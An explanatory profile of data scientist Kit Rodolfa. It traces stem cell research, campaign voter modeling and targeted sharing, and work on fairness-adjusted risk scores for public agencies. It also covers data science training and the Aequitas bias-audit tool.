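# Kit Rodolfa: career and work, from Carnegie Mellon's Data Science for Social Good to Stanford's RegLab

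## Education and early career: stem cells, election campaigns and the White House

Kit T. Rodolfa is a data scientist who works on machine learning for government, which uses statistical models that learn patterns from past records to help public agencies decide, for instance, whom to offer help first. Rodolfa works at Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) and previously spent several years in computer scientist Rayid Ghani's research group, first at the University of Chicago and then at Carnegie Mellon University. Stanford RegLab's *Kit Rodolfa* lists Rodolfa's research interests as the bias, fairness and interpretability of machine learning (whether a model treats some groups worse than others, and whether people can tell why it gave a particular answer), and the gap between the theory and practice of these methods.

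Rodolfa started out as a chemist, and spent most of the years from 2011 to 2016 working for Democratic candidates and a Democratic White House. The fullest dated record of that period is *Hillary for America* (Appleman, 2023), a staff directory of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. It lists bachelor's degrees in chemistry and physics from Harvey Mudd College (2004), an MPhil in chemistry from Cambridge (2005), a master's (2007) and doctorate (2009) in chemistry and chemical biology from Harvard, and a master's in public policy from Harvard's Kennedy School (2011). Stanford RegLab describes the doctorate as a PhD in stem cell biology. The directory probably gives the name of the degree program, and RegLab the subject of the research.

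### Motor neurons from a patient's skin

Rodolfa did that research in Kevin Eggan's laboratory at the Harvard Stem Cell Institute. Eggan wanted a supply of motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles move. These cells die in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, or Lou Gehrig's disease). Nobody had managed to isolate these cells from a patient and grow them in a dish. The alternative was to take another kind of cell from the patient, return it to a state like that of early embryonic cells, which can still become any tissue, and then make it develop into a motor neuron.

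Eggan first planned to do this by cloning, which requires donated human eggs. Harvard Gazette's *Neurons created from skin cells of elderly patients with ALS* recounts that the law barred the team from paying donors what they would have received for giving eggs for fertility treatment, and too few women volunteered. Meanwhile, Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University had found that four genes could turn ordinary adult cells into induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are very similar to embryonic stem cells but can be made without eggs. Eggan's group adopted the method. Rodolfa, then a graduate student, and John Dimos, a postdoctoral fellow, made the stem cells, tested their properties and were co-lead authors of the resulting paper. A team at Columbia University under Christopher Henderson found the patients and collected the skin.

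The researchers took skin cells from the arm of an 82-year-old woman with ALS and used viruses to insert the four genes (Yong, 2008, *Stem cells created from ALS patient and used to make neurons*). After two weeks they had small colonies of dividing cells with surface proteins like those of embryonic stem cells. They then added two small molecules. According to the review *Motor Neuron Disease in a Dish*, one of these, retinoic acid, pushes young cells toward becoming spinal cord, and the other activates a signaling pathway that directs them further toward becoming motor neurons. About 20% of the cells then had the active genes that mark a mature motor neuron.

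*Induced pluripotent stem cells generated from patients with ALS* appeared online in *Science* on July 31, 2008. According to its abstract, it had been unclear whether iPS cells could be made directly from elderly patients with chronic disease, and the paper showed that they could. The evidence was limited, though. The abstract mentions only the 82-year-old, while the Harvard Gazette also mentions her 89-year-old sister and reports that both had a mild form of ALS caused by a single inherited mutation. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, concluded at the time that neither age nor the progression of ALS should be an obstacle to making the cells. The evidence on age was good, but two mild cases could show little about progression.

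At the time of the paper, Eggan's group had motor neurons with an ALS mutation but had not seen them become diseased, and they still had to make neurons from a healthy person for comparison. Treatment was even further off because the cells were not safe to transplant into a patient. One of the four genes promotes cancer, and a virus can insert the genes it carries into the middle of another gene and disrupt it.

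Other researchers later worked on these gaps. Eggan, Lee Rubin and colleagues found a single chemical that could replace two of the four genes, including the cancer-promoting one, according to Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *New steps forward in cell reprogramming*. Later recipes also became far more efficient. *Motor Neuron Disease in a Dish*, which calls the 2008 paper "seminal", cites one that yields highly pure populations of motor neuron precursors in about two weeks. Unlike the two sisters, most people with ALS have no family history of it. *Modeling ALS with Patient-Derived iPSCs* describes how researchers at Keio University in Japan made stem cells from 32 such patients and six healthy people.

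### From the laboratory to campaign data

By then Rodolfa had left the field. In a welcome interview published by Stanford RegLab, Rodolfa recalled enjoying physics and chemistry in college but seeing little connection between them and any effect on the world. Stem cell research offered the prospect of such an effect, amid a good deal of hype, but the daily laboratory work still felt remote from the eventual medicine. The project's main success had been a dish of neurons that did not yet show signs of disease. "As a bit of an escape", Rodolfa began taking classes at the public policy school and found people there using data and the scientific method to design and test public programs. In an economics class, Rodolfa realized that "this is all the same math as those physics classes". After the PhD, Rodolfa enrolled in the policy degree full-time.

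Rodolfa described the result as a "cobbled-together set of skills" and a confusing résumé. Someone on the Democratic National Committee's digital team found the résumé interesting and offered Rodolfa an analytics internship. President Obama's re-election campaign was hiring then, and Appleman lists Rodolfa as digital modeling and engineering director in its analytics department from June 2011 to December 2012. By Rodolfa's account, the internship came after graduate school, which would place it in a short stretch of 2011.

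The analytics team, led by 30-year-old Dan Wagner, worked in a dark corner of the Chicago headquarters known as "the Cave". Benton Institute's *Google's Eric Schmidt Invests in Obama's Big Data Brains* repeats the common view that the team produced Obama's margin of five million votes. That view gives one department a lot of credit, and it can't be tested by rerunning the election without the team.

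Rayid Ghani joined the campaign as chief scientist in July 2011, after ten years as director of analytics at the consulting firm Accenture, where the work included forecasting sales for retail chains. One model estimated the final price of an eBay auction with 96% accuracy, according to Mother Jones' *Meet Obama’s Digital Gurus* (2012), which also calls Ghani a political novice. Ghani and Rodolfa began working together around the time of this campaign and continued at a startup and then at two universities.

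Much of Rodolfa's later work with public agencies took the same approach as the campaign's voter modeling, which was to give people scores. A risk score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of how likely an outcome is for a person or case. To build the model, an analyst starts with people for whom the answer is already known, such as several thousand voters who have told a canvasser whom they support. The model finds which facts in their records (age, address, past turnout) tend to go with each answer, then uses those patterns to score the other voters on the rolls. Volunteers don't have time to visit everyone, so the campaign sorts the list by score and starts at the top.

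The Obama campaign used several such numbers at once. MIT Technology Review's *Data Won the U.S. Election. Now Can It Save the World?* (2013) lists five that Ghani helped build:

- support for the president
- openness to being persuaded to support the president
- willingness to donate
- willingness to volunteer
- likelihood of voting

Combinations of scores mattered more than any single score. A strong supporter who was unlikely to vote needed a reminder, while a regular voter with middling support might need an argument. The persuasion score is harder to get right than the others because it estimates what a conversation would change. Talking to a voter who is already very likely to back the president can waste a volunteer's time. Elan Kriegel, who worked on the 2012 campaign and later ran analytics for Clinton, told On Wisconsin that the job was to work out which people a campaign could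 move to register, switch sides or turn out. Agencies that use scores to decide whom to help have the same difficulty, because the people at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most.

### Targeted sharing and Edgeflip

The scores were of little use for voters the campaign could not reach. People under 30 were the hardest to reach, and the campaign had no phone number for most of them. Obama's Facebook page had 25 million fans, but more of them were in Jakarta than in any other city, and the campaign could not aim an ordinary post at particular voters. In August 2012, it released a tool called targeted sharing to solve this problem. Ghani explains the steps in *What can non-profits learn from social media targeting*. A supporter authorized the campaign's Facebook app, which read the supporter's list of friends and related data. Models then selected the few friends who were most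 worth approaching, such as persuadable voters in swing states, and most likely to listen to that supporter. The app showed the supporter those friends' names and suggested something to send them.

More than a million supporters signed up in three months, which gave the campaign potential access to over 200 million people. Half of the users who saw suggestions shared something with an average of 10 to 15 friends, and 15% of those friends clicked. At those rates, a hundred supporters who saw suggestions would have produced roughly 75 to 110 clicks. Ghani also compared the model's choices with random ones. Supporters were 15 to 20% more likely to share when the model had picked the friends, and content from people the model rated as influential drew five times the response.

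Comparison with random suggestions is the right test, and the fivefold difference is large. But by then Ghani was looking for customers for a commercial version, and the figures measure clicks and shares, not votes.

MIT Technology Review credits the idea to Ghani. It is unclear how much of the tool was Rodolfa's work. Rodolfa's job title, digital modeling and engineering director, suggests some connection to it, but Ghani's acknowledgments name ten builders and not Rodolfa. The omission is weak evidence either way, because Ghani was writing on behalf of the startup, which Rodolfa had co-founded, and was thanking other people on the campaign.

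The privacy criticism intensified in March 2018, after news that the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the Facebook data of millions of people through a personality quiz. Conservatives replied that Obama's campaign had done much the same. Its app had collected data about supporters' friends without those friends' consent. The Benton Institute's *Obama Campaign’s “Targeted Share” App Also Used Facebook Data* quotes Carol Davidsen, who had worked on the campaign's media analytics, boasting in 2015 that "we were actually able to download the entire social network of the US".

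The campaign's veterans answered that they had been open about what they were doing. Betsy Hoover said in WUNC's *How Does Cambridge Analytica Flap Compare With Obama's Campaign Tactics?* (2018) that the app followed Facebook's terms and showed each user which data it would take and how the campaign would use them. Jim Messina, the campaign manager, said Cambridge Analytica had got its data by fraud, whereas the campaign "told voters what they were sharing and for what purpose", according to Fox Business' *Obama campaign advisers say they used Facebook data properly*.

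The campaign asked in its own name, while the quiz gathered data under false pretenses and passed them to a third party. PolitiFact notes that Obama's staff matched friends with public voter records and asked a supporter to contact them, whereas Cambridge Analytica built psychological profiles and aimed advertisements at people directly. These differences don't answer the complaint about the friends, because only the supporter saw the permission screen and could hardly consent for several hundred other people. Snopes confirms that the campaign collected friends' data and that Facebook's policy then allowed it, for Mitt Romney's campaign as well as Obama's. Facebook ended this kind of access in 2015.

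The startup Edgeflip grew directly out of the tool. Ghani founded it in January 2013 with two other campaign members, and Wellfound's *Edgeflip careers* lists Rodolfa and Ghani as founders and records $1.8 million in seed funding that February. The plan was to sell targeted sharing to nonprofits. In an example from MIT Technology Review, the Red Cross needs people to clean up after a hurricane, and the app prompts each supporter to pass the appeal to friends who are young, live in the storm zone and have shown interest in what the supporter shares. For a donation appeal, it would pick friends who are older, live farther away and have given before. Like the original tool, the app used friends' names and personal details, which raised the same question about their consent.

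Rodolfa stayed until September 2013. Ghani had meanwhile started Data Science for Social Good, a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago. By 2014 Ghani held a position at the university, though SXSW's *2014 Schedule* (2014) still listed him as Edgeflip's co-founder.

### The White House, the Clinton campaign and Devoted Health

From Edgeflip, Rodolfa went to the White House as director of digital analytics, a title that also appears in the 2014 staff list reproduced by OpenTheBooks. The post was in the Office of Digital Strategy. According to CDO Club's *President Barack Obama names White House’s first-ever Chief Digital Officer, Jason Goldman* (2015), the office was formerly the "new media team", and its head took charge of the White House's digital outreach. Rodolfa has described the two years there as work on access to health care and on citizen engagement. This was Rodolfa's first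 government job, but it involved communicating with the public rather than agency decisions about inspections or benefits.

In September 2015 Rodolfa joined Clinton's presidential campaign in Brooklyn. Stanford RegLab gives Rodolfa's title as Chief Data Scientist, while Appleman gives it as Director of Data Science. Rodolfa led the data science group, one of ten groups in Kriegel's analytics department of more than 150 people. Appleman names 14 others in the group. Several had doctorates in political science, but others had trained in physics, biomedical engineering or environmental engineering, so Rodolfa's move from chemistry to voter data was less unusual there than it might seem.

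Rodolfa's last job before academic research was almost certainly at Devoted Health, a company that sells health insurance and provides care to older Americans. Rodolfa led its first data science efforts. Stanford RegLab's biography gives no dates for this work, but other records narrow them down. The company's job advertisement, *Staff Data Scientist, Health Services*, puts its founding in 2017, after the Clinton campaign had ended. DJ Patil became head of technology that September, according to the résumé that U.S. Congress (2020) published for a hearing. By September 2019 the company had another director of data science, Chris Albon, according to the Google Cloud Podcast (2019).

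Rodolfa probably joined Devoted Health in or soon after 2017 and then moved to Chicago, though the two jobs may have overlapped briefly. Stanford RegLab's biography lists the posts with known dates in reverse chronological order, and it places Devoted Health between the Clinton campaign and the years with Ghani's group. In the interview, Rodolfa also mentions both startups before describing Chicago as a first experience of combining academic research with putting policy into practice. The interview is weaker evidence than the biography because Rodolfa also mentions Edgeflip after the Clinton campaign, although Edgeflip came more than two years before it.

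## Field studies with Rayid Ghani at Chicago and Carnegie Mellon

Rodolfa next worked in Ghani's Data Science and Public Policy group, which built statistical models with public agencies and drew many of its research questions from difficulties in that work. The group began as a center at the University of Chicago. Ghani joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in the fall of 2019 (Prastien, 2019, *Rayid Ghani, Pioneer in Applying AI to Social Issues, Joins Carnegie Mellon*), and the group moved there too.

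Stanford RegLab lists Rodolfa as a senior research scientist at Chicago and Carnegie Mellon but gives no dates. The job probably began between 2017, when Devoted Health was founded, and November 2018, by which time Rodolfa had co-written the group's preprint on auditing models for bias. It lasted until at least October 2021, when *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021) described Rodolfa as a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon.

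Ghani co-authored all the papers discussed below. Erika Salomon worked with Rodolfa on studies of people returning to jail or court in Los Angeles and in Johnson County, Kansas. Hemank Lamba, a postdoctoral researcher, worked on fairness, and Kasun Amarasinghe was lead author of a paper on explaining models to the people who use them.

### Misdemeanor cases in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office handles misdemeanors and sees some of the same people repeatedly. Its Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit wanted to offer them social services in place of ordinary sentencing. Prosecutors have very little time between a booking and a decision, and some of the records were on paper, so staff had to prepare a plan before the person came back. They could do this for perhaps 150 people.

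*Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for choosing the 150. The office's records covered about 2.5 million cases from 1995 to 2017 but didn't link cases involving the same person. The team linked them by matching names, birth dates and addresses, and identified about 1.5 million people. The model then estimated the chance that each person with more than one earlier case or booking would have another within six months.

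In the first half of 2017, 4.4% of these 415,614 people had a new case or booking. Among the 150 with the highest risk scores, 109 did, or 73%. The team also made predictions for the second half of the year before it had any data for those months, and 104 of the 150 (69%) had a new case or booking. The second result is more convincing because information from the future could not have leaked into the model.

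The 73% is the list's precision, which is the share of people on the list who need help. Recall is the share of people who need help that the list includes. "Need" here means coming back with a new case or booking. Since 18,374 people came back and there were only 150 places, even a perfect list would have had a recall of 0.8%.

The team chose equal recall across racial and ethnic groups as its fairness goal. Leaving someone off the list by mistake denied them help, while including someone by mistake wasted staff time but did that person little harm, since nobody would act on the plan unless a new case arose. The office could reach only a few of the people in need, so the team wanted those few to reflect how need was spread across groups. With a single ranking, recall was similar for Black and white people but clearly lower for Hispanic people.

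Equalizing recall within the 150 places lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or three fewer correct names. The office could instead keep all 150 people and add others from the underrepresented groups, for a total of 218. The team also proposed a more ambitious goal of setting each group's recall in proportion to how often its members came back. This would direct more help to groups with more repeat cases and might narrow the existing gaps over time. Meeting this goal would either lower precision by the same two points or require expanding the list to 228 people.

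Rodolfa and colleagues considered the choice among these options a policy judgment for the office. The office was still putting the system in place when they wrote. They had assumed that the plans would help people, and said that the office should test this.

### Four more settings

A fairness–accuracy trade-off is the accuracy lost when analysts adjust a model to treat groups more equally. In Los Angeles the loss was three names, though many researchers expected such trade-offs to be large enough to force hard choices. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani looked for the trade-off in four more settings in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. Rodolfa and Ghani conceived the study, Rodolfa developed the method and wrote the first draft, and Rodolfa and Lamba wrote the software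 and ran the analysis.

| Setting | Outcome predicted | Records | How common | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | Jail booking within a year | 61,192 people, 2013–2019 | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 4,593 properties, 2011–2017 | 43% | 500 | Neighborhoods with median income above or below $55,000 |
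| School dropout, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 801,242 students, 2009–2018 | 25% | 10,000 | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
| Classroom crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | Request not fully funded in four months | 210,310 requests, 2010–2014 | 24% | 1,000 | High-poverty schools and others |

The first three were projects with government agencies, and the number of places reflected what each agency could handle. Johnson County supplied records from its jail, police, ambulances and mental health center. San Jose's data included past violations and building permits, and El Salvador's covered attendance, repeated grades and family circumstances. DonorsChoose, a nonprofit through which teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies, was not a partner, and the team invented a program to help struggling requests. The team added this case because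 the data are public, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

The method replaces the single cut-off score with a separate one for each group. The analysts rank the people in each group by risk score, using data from a past period whose outcomes they know. They calculate the group's recall so far at each position in its ranking, which can only rise or stay level further down. They then merge the rankings in order of recall and stop when all the places are full. For two groups and *k* places, they find *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub> = *k* such that recall is as nearly equal as possible. In the next period, the *k*<sub>A</sub> highest-scoring people in group A and the *k*<sub>B</sub> highest-scoring in group B get the places.

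In an invented example, an agency has 100 places, and 120 people in group A and 80 in group B need help:

| | One ranked list | Adjusted cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| People in A who need help and get a place | 60 (recall 50%) | 47 (recall 39%) |
| People in B who need help and get a place | 20 (recall 25%) | 31 (recall 39%) |
| Precision | 80% | 78% |

The total number of people in need who get help falls by only two, but it falls by 13 in group A and rises by 11 in group B. A small change in precision can therefore hide a larger change in who gets help.

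Rodolfa and colleagues set the cut-offs on one period and measured the results on a later one, to imitate real use. Without adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The largest gap, in El Salvador, was 250%, but it came from only five test periods and varied a lot. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) reports gaps of 30 to 100% before adjustment in the same four settings.

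Adjusted cut-offs greatly reduced the gaps, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. In a first experiment with many models for Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. None of the differences across the four settings was statistically significant (p-values ran from 0.47 to 0.84). With five to ten test periods per setting, the tests could easily have missed a small loss of precision, so the size of the differences is better evidence than the p-values.

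The team also tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This was no more accurate than the simpler approach, and it was worse at equalizing recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Johnson County population in the study. With so few people in the group, a model could score well for them by chance. When the team resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the two approaches did about equally well.

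### Why theory still predicts a cost

If risk scores are correct probabilities, the 100 people with the highest scores give the best expected precision of any list of 100. Changing the list to equalize recall can't improve expected precision, but it might reduce it only slightly or not at all.

The loss depends on how much the people who lose places and the people who gain them differ in how likely they are to need help. Suppose the adjustment in the example moves 20 places from group A to group B. If 13 of the 20 people who lose a place needed help (65%), and 11 of the 20 who gain one did (55%), the list has two fewer correct names. If the gap were one percentage point, the expected loss would be a fifth of a name, too small to detect amid the normal variation from one period to the next.

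Rodolfa and colleagues suggested that short lists keep this gap small because people just above and just below a high cut-off are all quite likely to need help. They expected a larger gap where a model predicts much less well for one group than for another, since the agency would have to go further down that group's ranking to find the same share of its people in need. They had not fully tested either explanation.

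The study is good evidence against assuming that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy, but it doesn't contradict the theory. In Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the paper, Aupperlee quotes Rodolfa as wanting researchers to "stop accepting this assumption of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness". His statement goes further than the evidence, which covers five settings chosen and analyzed by one research group.

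### Where the result may not hold

Equal recall makes sense when an agency is giving people something they want. When a high score can lead to jail or a fine, the main harm falls on people the model flags by mistake, so an agency would want to equalize the rate of those mistakes across groups instead. Unless its predictions are perfect, no model can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, so the agency has to choose among them.

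Recall also depends on how an agency records need. The Johnson County model predicts jail bookings, while the county is offering mental health care. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model with equal recall for bookings will not find people with mental illness at equal rates in both groups. This was less of a problem in Los Angeles, because the plans were only for people who came back with a new case. An agency also can no longer measure recall directly once its program prevents the outcome, because nobody can tell whether someone who received help and stayed out of jail would have gone back without it.

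The number of places in a program matters too. In Johnson County, the team tried lists of different lengths and found that equalizing recall did not reduce precision at any of them. But in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) found that the county's model ranked Black, white and Hispanic people about equally well only near the top of the list. Further down, it did worse for Black people. A county that could help thousands might therefore lose more precision by equalizing recall than one that can help a few hundred.

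Separate cut-offs require the agency to know each person's group. Officials often propose removing race or another sensitive fact from the data instead, and Lamba and colleagues tested this in all four settings. It narrowed the gaps somewhat in El Salvador and at DonorsChoose, had no effect in San Jose, and made the Johnson County models slightly less fair on average. Removing a fact can fail to help because other facts in the records can stand in for it. Only methods with separate cut-offs removed the gaps consistently, and even these can't do much for very small groups. In Johnson County, people of other or unknown race made up 0.4% of the data, and the analysts counted them with white people.

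In the United States, the law may limit fairness adjustments more than the statistics do. The Los Angeles paper discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court employment case. Joshua Kroll and colleagues had suggested that its reasoning might forbid adjusting an algorithm's results by race after the fact. Other scholars replied that the harm in *Ricci* was taking back a benefit already awarded, and that an agency may still improve how it makes future decisions. This exchange predates the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, which probably makes racial cut-offs at a public agency harder to defend. Adjusting by neighborhood income, as in San Jose, carries much less legal risk.

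### Did the outreach help?

The Johnson County project began in 2016, and its first paper, from 2018, has Salomon and Ghani among its authors but not Rodolfa. The same research group and county staff wrote the 2025 preprint, so its fairness results are not an independent replication. The preprint mainly adds a randomized trial of the outreach itself.

A county crisis team could contact 100 extra people a month. The researchers took about 8,000 residents who had a history of mental health needs and had left jail within the past three years, and randomly assigned them either to be eligible for this outreach or to receive only the existing services. Each month they picked 40 people from the top of the high-risk fifth, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the lowest two fifths. The crisis team did not know each person's risk tier. The researchers enrolled people between May 2019 and January 2020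 and followed each of them for a year.

More than half of the people in the high-risk tier went back to jail within the year, which confirmed that the model could predict new cases. In this tier, outreach also had its largest effects on use of mental health services, ambulance calls and contact with the criminal justice system. This was uncertain beforehand, because the people at highest risk might have needed far more than the team could give.

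The preprint's text gives 3,221 participants, but the group sizes in its table add up to 1,523. The model was only modestly better than the much simpler method of ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year. In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail, which Rodolfa and colleagues describe as a 12% improvement over that method. A county without a data science team could get most of the benefit by counting bookings.

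### Explaining scores to the people who use them

A caseworker with a list of names still has to decide whether to believe each score and what to do about it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, asked what explanations of a model could contribute. A journal version followed in 2023. Drawing on their experience of more than a hundred projects, they described five uses:

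- Developers can find mistakes. If a police department's model relies heavily on the status of a misconduct case, it may be using a decision made after the date of the prediction.
- Senior officials can judge whether the model's general workings are reasonable before adopting it.
- Front-line staff can decide whether to act on a particular score. If 5% of homes have lead hazards, a model that is right 30% of the time is far better than random inspections but still wrong about most of the homes it flags.
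- Front-line staff can choose the kind of help. A student at risk of dropping out because of bullying needs something different from a student with no way to get to school.
- The people affected can correct false records, appeal, or learn what they could change to get a different result.

Some models are simple enough for a person to read directly. For the rest, researchers have developed methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues found two gaps in this work. First, most studies tested the methods using standard datasets and paid online participants, and the few more practical ones lacked a real policy problem, real users or a proper experiment. Second, researchers were building general tools for "transparency" with no particular user or decision in mind.

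They proposed experiments in which some staff see explanations and others don't. For decisions about whom to help, they would measure success by the precision of the final list, because staff may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. Choosing what kind of help to give is probably the hardest use to support, because LIME and SHAP show what the model relied on, which may not be what caused the person's trouble. The bibliography *Kit T. Rodolfa* includes a 2024 conference paper on designing such experiments.

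## Teaching data science and building a fairness audit tool

Ghani's group also trained people to do this kind of work, mainly through the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) fellowship, which Ghani founded at the University of Chicago in 2013. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Making Meaningful Impact*, the idea came partly from a talk Ghani gave that year to graduate students in machine learning. The students had not realized that their skills could help with social problems. Ghani had expected them to know about these problems but find them uninteresting. Ghani was also asking agencies and nonprofits why they used data so little. Some did not see how machine learning applied to their problems, some had no staff who could do it, and others had the staff but no suitable tools.

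### How the fellowship works

DSSG fellows are current or recent undergraduate and graduate students from fields such as computer science, statistics, physics and public policy. They work full-time for 12 weeks on a problem from a government agency or nonprofit, in teams of three or four led by an experienced mentor.

DSSG considers hundreds of possible projects a year, and its *What Makes a Strong Data Science for Social Good Project Partner?* (2026) sets out the requirements. A project has to improve a specific decision the partner already makes, such as whom to contact first, and a team has to be able to finish it in a summer. The partner needs detailed records with clear outcomes, legal permission to share them, and a plan for using and evaluating the result. DSSG generally turns down website design, purely descriptive reports and long-term data collection.

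The partner also assigns one or two people to help define the project, meet the team every week and comment on prototypes. DSSG says that, in its experience, the partner is the strongest predictor of a project's success, but it gives no figures.

In return, partners get models, software prototypes, training and contact with other partners, according to DSSG's *What do you get as a Project Partner?*. The fellows hand over tested code, documentation and a technical report. DSSG's *What to Expect* warns that after the fellows leave, the partner and the permanent staff still have much work to do to validate and extend the system. It also tells fellows to expect to spend at least as much time talking about the data as manipulating it.

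The fellowship moved to Carnegie Mellon with Ghani, but the pandemic delayed its first summer there until 2022, when 24 fellows completed six projects. One team worked on the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which sends more than two million calls a year to about 200 call centers. The fellows had no data on each center's capacity or current wait, so they used past calls to predict how likely a center was to answer at a given time. They then built a simulator to test other ways of routing calls. Carnegie Mellon predicts in an article that the new routing will save lives, but the gains it describes are projections. DSSG did not run the Pittsburgh fellowship in 2025 and planned to bring it back in 2026.

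Stanford RegLab says Rodolfa "helped run" the fellowship but doesn't give years or duties. Rodolfa was probably involved before moving to Carnegie Mellon, since a paper on training that Rodolfa co-wrote at Chicago draws on experience with DSSG students.

### A residency for data scientists

*An Experience-Centered Approach to Training Effective Data Scientists* (2019), by Rodolfa, De Unánue and colleagues, proposes that universities train data scientists somewhat as hospitals train new doctors. They had earlier released it as a preprint under a title that describes the proposal better, *A Clinical Approach to Training Effective Data Scientists*.

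Rodolfa and colleagues divided the job into six skills: defining the problem, preparing data, modeling, evaluating results, professional ethics and communication. They thought existing master's programs taught modeling techniques well but gave students little practice in choosing a method for a real problem, handling messy data, working within an organization's limits or explaining results to the people in charge.

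Their main example is a health department that wants to find homes with lead hazards before a child is poisoned. Students would practice almost none of the work involved if they were given a clean data set and told to maximize accuracy. The team finds that a faulty data transfer caused the missing values in a file of nutrition benefits. The number of blood tests changed sharply 17 years earlier because of a new testing policy, so the older records are no use for training the model. Inspectors can visit 250 homes a month, so the team judges its models by their precision among the 250 homes they rank highest. In a year-long trial, the department then inspects a random half of those homes each month.

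The proposed master's degree takes three years. After a summer course in mathematics and programming, first-year students complete three practice projects of three months each, with lessons timed to match the project work. An ethics lesson might cover privacy while students are acquiring data, and a later one might cover fairness measures while they are building models. They then spend a summer with the partner whose problem they will work on for the next two years. Classes drop to between three and six hours a week in the second year, and third-year students also mentor newer ones. The partner helps judge the final oral defense. Teams stay small because, in DSSG's experience, students in groups of more than three or four tend to divide up the work and miss parts of it.

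The evidence for all this is thin. Rodolfa and colleagues cite a survey in which employers stressed communication and practical experience, and some reports of good results from project-based courses. The rest of their evidence comes from their own teaching, and they had not yet tried the degree. They acknowledge that there seem to be no data on the effect of medical residency, the model for their proposal. They suggest offering the new degree alongside an existing one and comparing the graduates. This would be a useful test, although students who choose two years of project work may differ from the others from the start.

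### The Carnegie Mellon courses

Rodolfa also co-developed courses for machine learning students and for policy students, including Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab. Its fall 2020 course page, *Data Analysis / Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab* (2020), lists Ghani and Rodolfa as instructors. Similar courses at Chicago, dating from 2015, preceded it, according to Ghani's *Teaching*.

Students needed to know Python and to have taken graduate courses in machine learning already. They formed 18 teams on four projects, with the labels Schools, Turnout, Bills and EPA, and most weeks each team had a 15-minute meeting with an instructor. The lectures followed the order of a project:

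- defining the problem, obtaining data and linking records
- choosing a baseline, building models and testing them on later periods
- interpreting the model as a whole, then its individual predictions
- measuring and reducing bias
- establishing cause and effect, and designing a field trial

Quizzes counted for 10% of the grade, and the final report and code for 20%. Students could design a field trial in one semester but not run one. The three-year degree was meant to fill gaps like this.

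The other course was probably Machine Learning in Practice, which later had the number 10-718, one of the lab's two course numbers. DSSG keeps materials for both courses on its code page. Carnegie Mellon was still offering Machine Learning in Practice in spring 2026, according to *10-718 ML in Practice* (2026). Rodolfa later named training scientists for applied work as one of RegLab's goals.

### How Aequitas checks a model

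In May 2018, the Chicago group released Aequitas, free software for checking whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Rodolfa was seventh of eight authors on the paper describing it, *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018). Programmers can use the software as a Python library or from the command line, and people who do not program can use a website. The website had 1,300 users by the time of the paper.

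An audit has five steps:

1. The user uploads a table with a row for each person, containing the model's score or decision, the actual outcome, and characteristics such as race, sex and age. Aequitas does not need the model itself, which makes it suitable for outside auditors, according to *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023).
2. If the table contains scores, a cut-off turns them into decisions.
3. Aequitas counts each group's false positives (people on the list who do not need help) and false negatives (people who need help but are not on the list). It uses them to calculate four error rates.
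4. The user chooses a reference group, such as the largest group or a historically favored one. Aequitas divides every other group's error rates by those of the reference group.
5. A group passes if the ratio is between *τ* and 1/*τ*, where the user sets *τ*. Under the "80% rule", *τ* is 0.8, so any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 passes.

In an invented example, group A is the reference group and has 1,000 people, of whom 200 need help. The list includes 100 people from group A, of whom 80 need help. Group B has 500 people, of whom 100 need help. The list includes 30 people from group B, of whom 24 need help.

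| Error rate | Calculation | A | B | B ÷ A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | False positives ÷ everyone on the list | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | Pass |
| False omission rate | False negatives ÷ everyone off the list | 13.3% | 16.2% | 1.21 | Pass |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone who does not need help | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.60 | Fail |
| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ everyone who needs help | 60% | 76% | 1.27 | Fail |

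The same list passes two tests and fails two, so the result depends on which rate the user cares about. Early users complained that they had too many measures and no guidance. The team then worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a suitable measure. It leads to the false omission rate or the false negative rate (100% minus recall) for programs that help people, and to the false discovery or false positive rate for programs that can hurt people.

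### What an audit can't establish

Saleiro and colleagues used Aequitas on three of the group's own projects, and their results show how easy it is to misread a ratio. One of the projects was evidently the Los Angeles one, although they did not name the city. The model had a precision of 73%, compared with 43% for the city's existing method, which ranked people by recent contact with the criminal justice system. Because there were only 150 places, every group's false negative rate was close to 100%, so the ratios between groups' rates would have been close to 1.

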